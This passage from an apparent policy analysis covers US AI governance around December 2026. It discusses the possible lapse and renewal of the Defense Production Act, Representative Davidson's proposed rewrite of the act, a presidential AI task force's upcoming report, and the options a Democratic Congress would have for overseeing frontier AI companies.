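| 3 January 2027 | The new Congress takes office | Democrats have won both chambers |
| 3 January 2027 | The defense bill dies if Congress has not passed it | Passed by the House, stalled in the Senate |
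| About 1 February 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force's report is due | Its charter may allow more time |

Congress has been extending the DPA for short periods. One extension ran to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and a later one ran to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's 2 August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date to 11 December. Trump signed the funding law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and The Trucker (2026) reports that the law extended the defense production powers.

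If the DPA lapsed, the president could no longer use it to issue new priority or allocation orders, or to demand information from AI companies. Some parts of the act are permanent, including antitrust protection for government-approved agreements, so he could still protect companies that agreed to slow down from antitrust liability. The export-control law that Lutnick used against Fable 5 does not expire on 11 December either. A lapse would therefore weaken the government's power to accelerate AI more than its power to restrict it. The lapse might not last, since Congress backdated the renewal after the 1990–91 gap.

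Trump has reasons to want the DPA renewed. Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that Trump believed the DPA and other existing laws already let the government control dangerous AI. Experts warned that nobody had tested these laws on frontier models.

The DPA's extension will probably depend on the next funding bill. Negotiators were discussing a stopgap lasting until late March, according to Hindustan Times' *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits*, and the main obstacle was a Democratic demand to limit the war with Iran. *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits* (Henderson, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, wanted to publish the text that weekend. The betting site Polymarket put the chance of a shutdown by 12 December at 17.5 percent, according to The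 Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). The chance that the DPA lapses could differ, because Congress could fund the government without extending the act.

The annual defense bill might carry larger changes. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but a Senate vote to proceed failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against (Riley, *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*). Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected informal talks between the two chambers and noted that Congress had passed a defense bill 65 years in a row. The negotiators might also attach the bill to the stopgap.

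In June, Representative Warren Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a rewrite of the DPA to the House bill. Under the rewrite, the president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Such controls would end after a year unless he extended them by up to 180 days. The time limit would constrain him more than the emergency requirement, because a president can declare a national emergency himself. The maximum fine for disobeying an order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.

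Davidson's amendment would also keep government holdings acquired under the DPA below 15 percent of a company. Officials could buy shares only if the company could not raise more money privately on reasonable terms, and they would have to sell as soon as commercially feasible. A leading AI company that can raise billions from investors would not qualify, so officials could not use the DPA to buy the public stakes Trump has suggested. But they could waive regulations to obtain critical technologies faster.

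The Force's deadline is about 1 February if the 120 days began when Trump announced it on 4 October. *The Task Force Is Real* (The White Rabbit Report, 2026), a newsletter that cites POLITICO, says the charter allows an extension and calls for advice on civil liberties, standards for models and overregulation. The Force's report can recommend a takeover or a licensing law but cannot put either into effect. According to the newsletter, the Justice Department has since set up its own task force to work with Clayton and advise on, among other things, laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

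By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. With every Democrat in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 40 House Republicans and at least 11 Republican senators would have to vote for it. Wiblin thinks this would be very hard at today's level of concern without weakening the rules until they were of little use.

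He sees more chance of progress where the president cannot veto a measure or would find it hard to. Congress could put money for the government's AI testing centre into a bill the president needs, and the Senate could reject nominees. He also thinks both parties might support a law requiring companies to secure their model weights before training more powerful models. Such a law would put a condition on training, which no federal law now does.

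Committees could also question AI companies under oath about which models they are training, how much computing power they use and which safety tests they have not published. The government would then lose less visibility into AI development, without any new law. Trump has already moved to keep some control over the answers. Defense Daily reports that he told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks them for information and to work with the White House on the response. Most of the leading AI developers have federal contracts, so the instruction applies to them.
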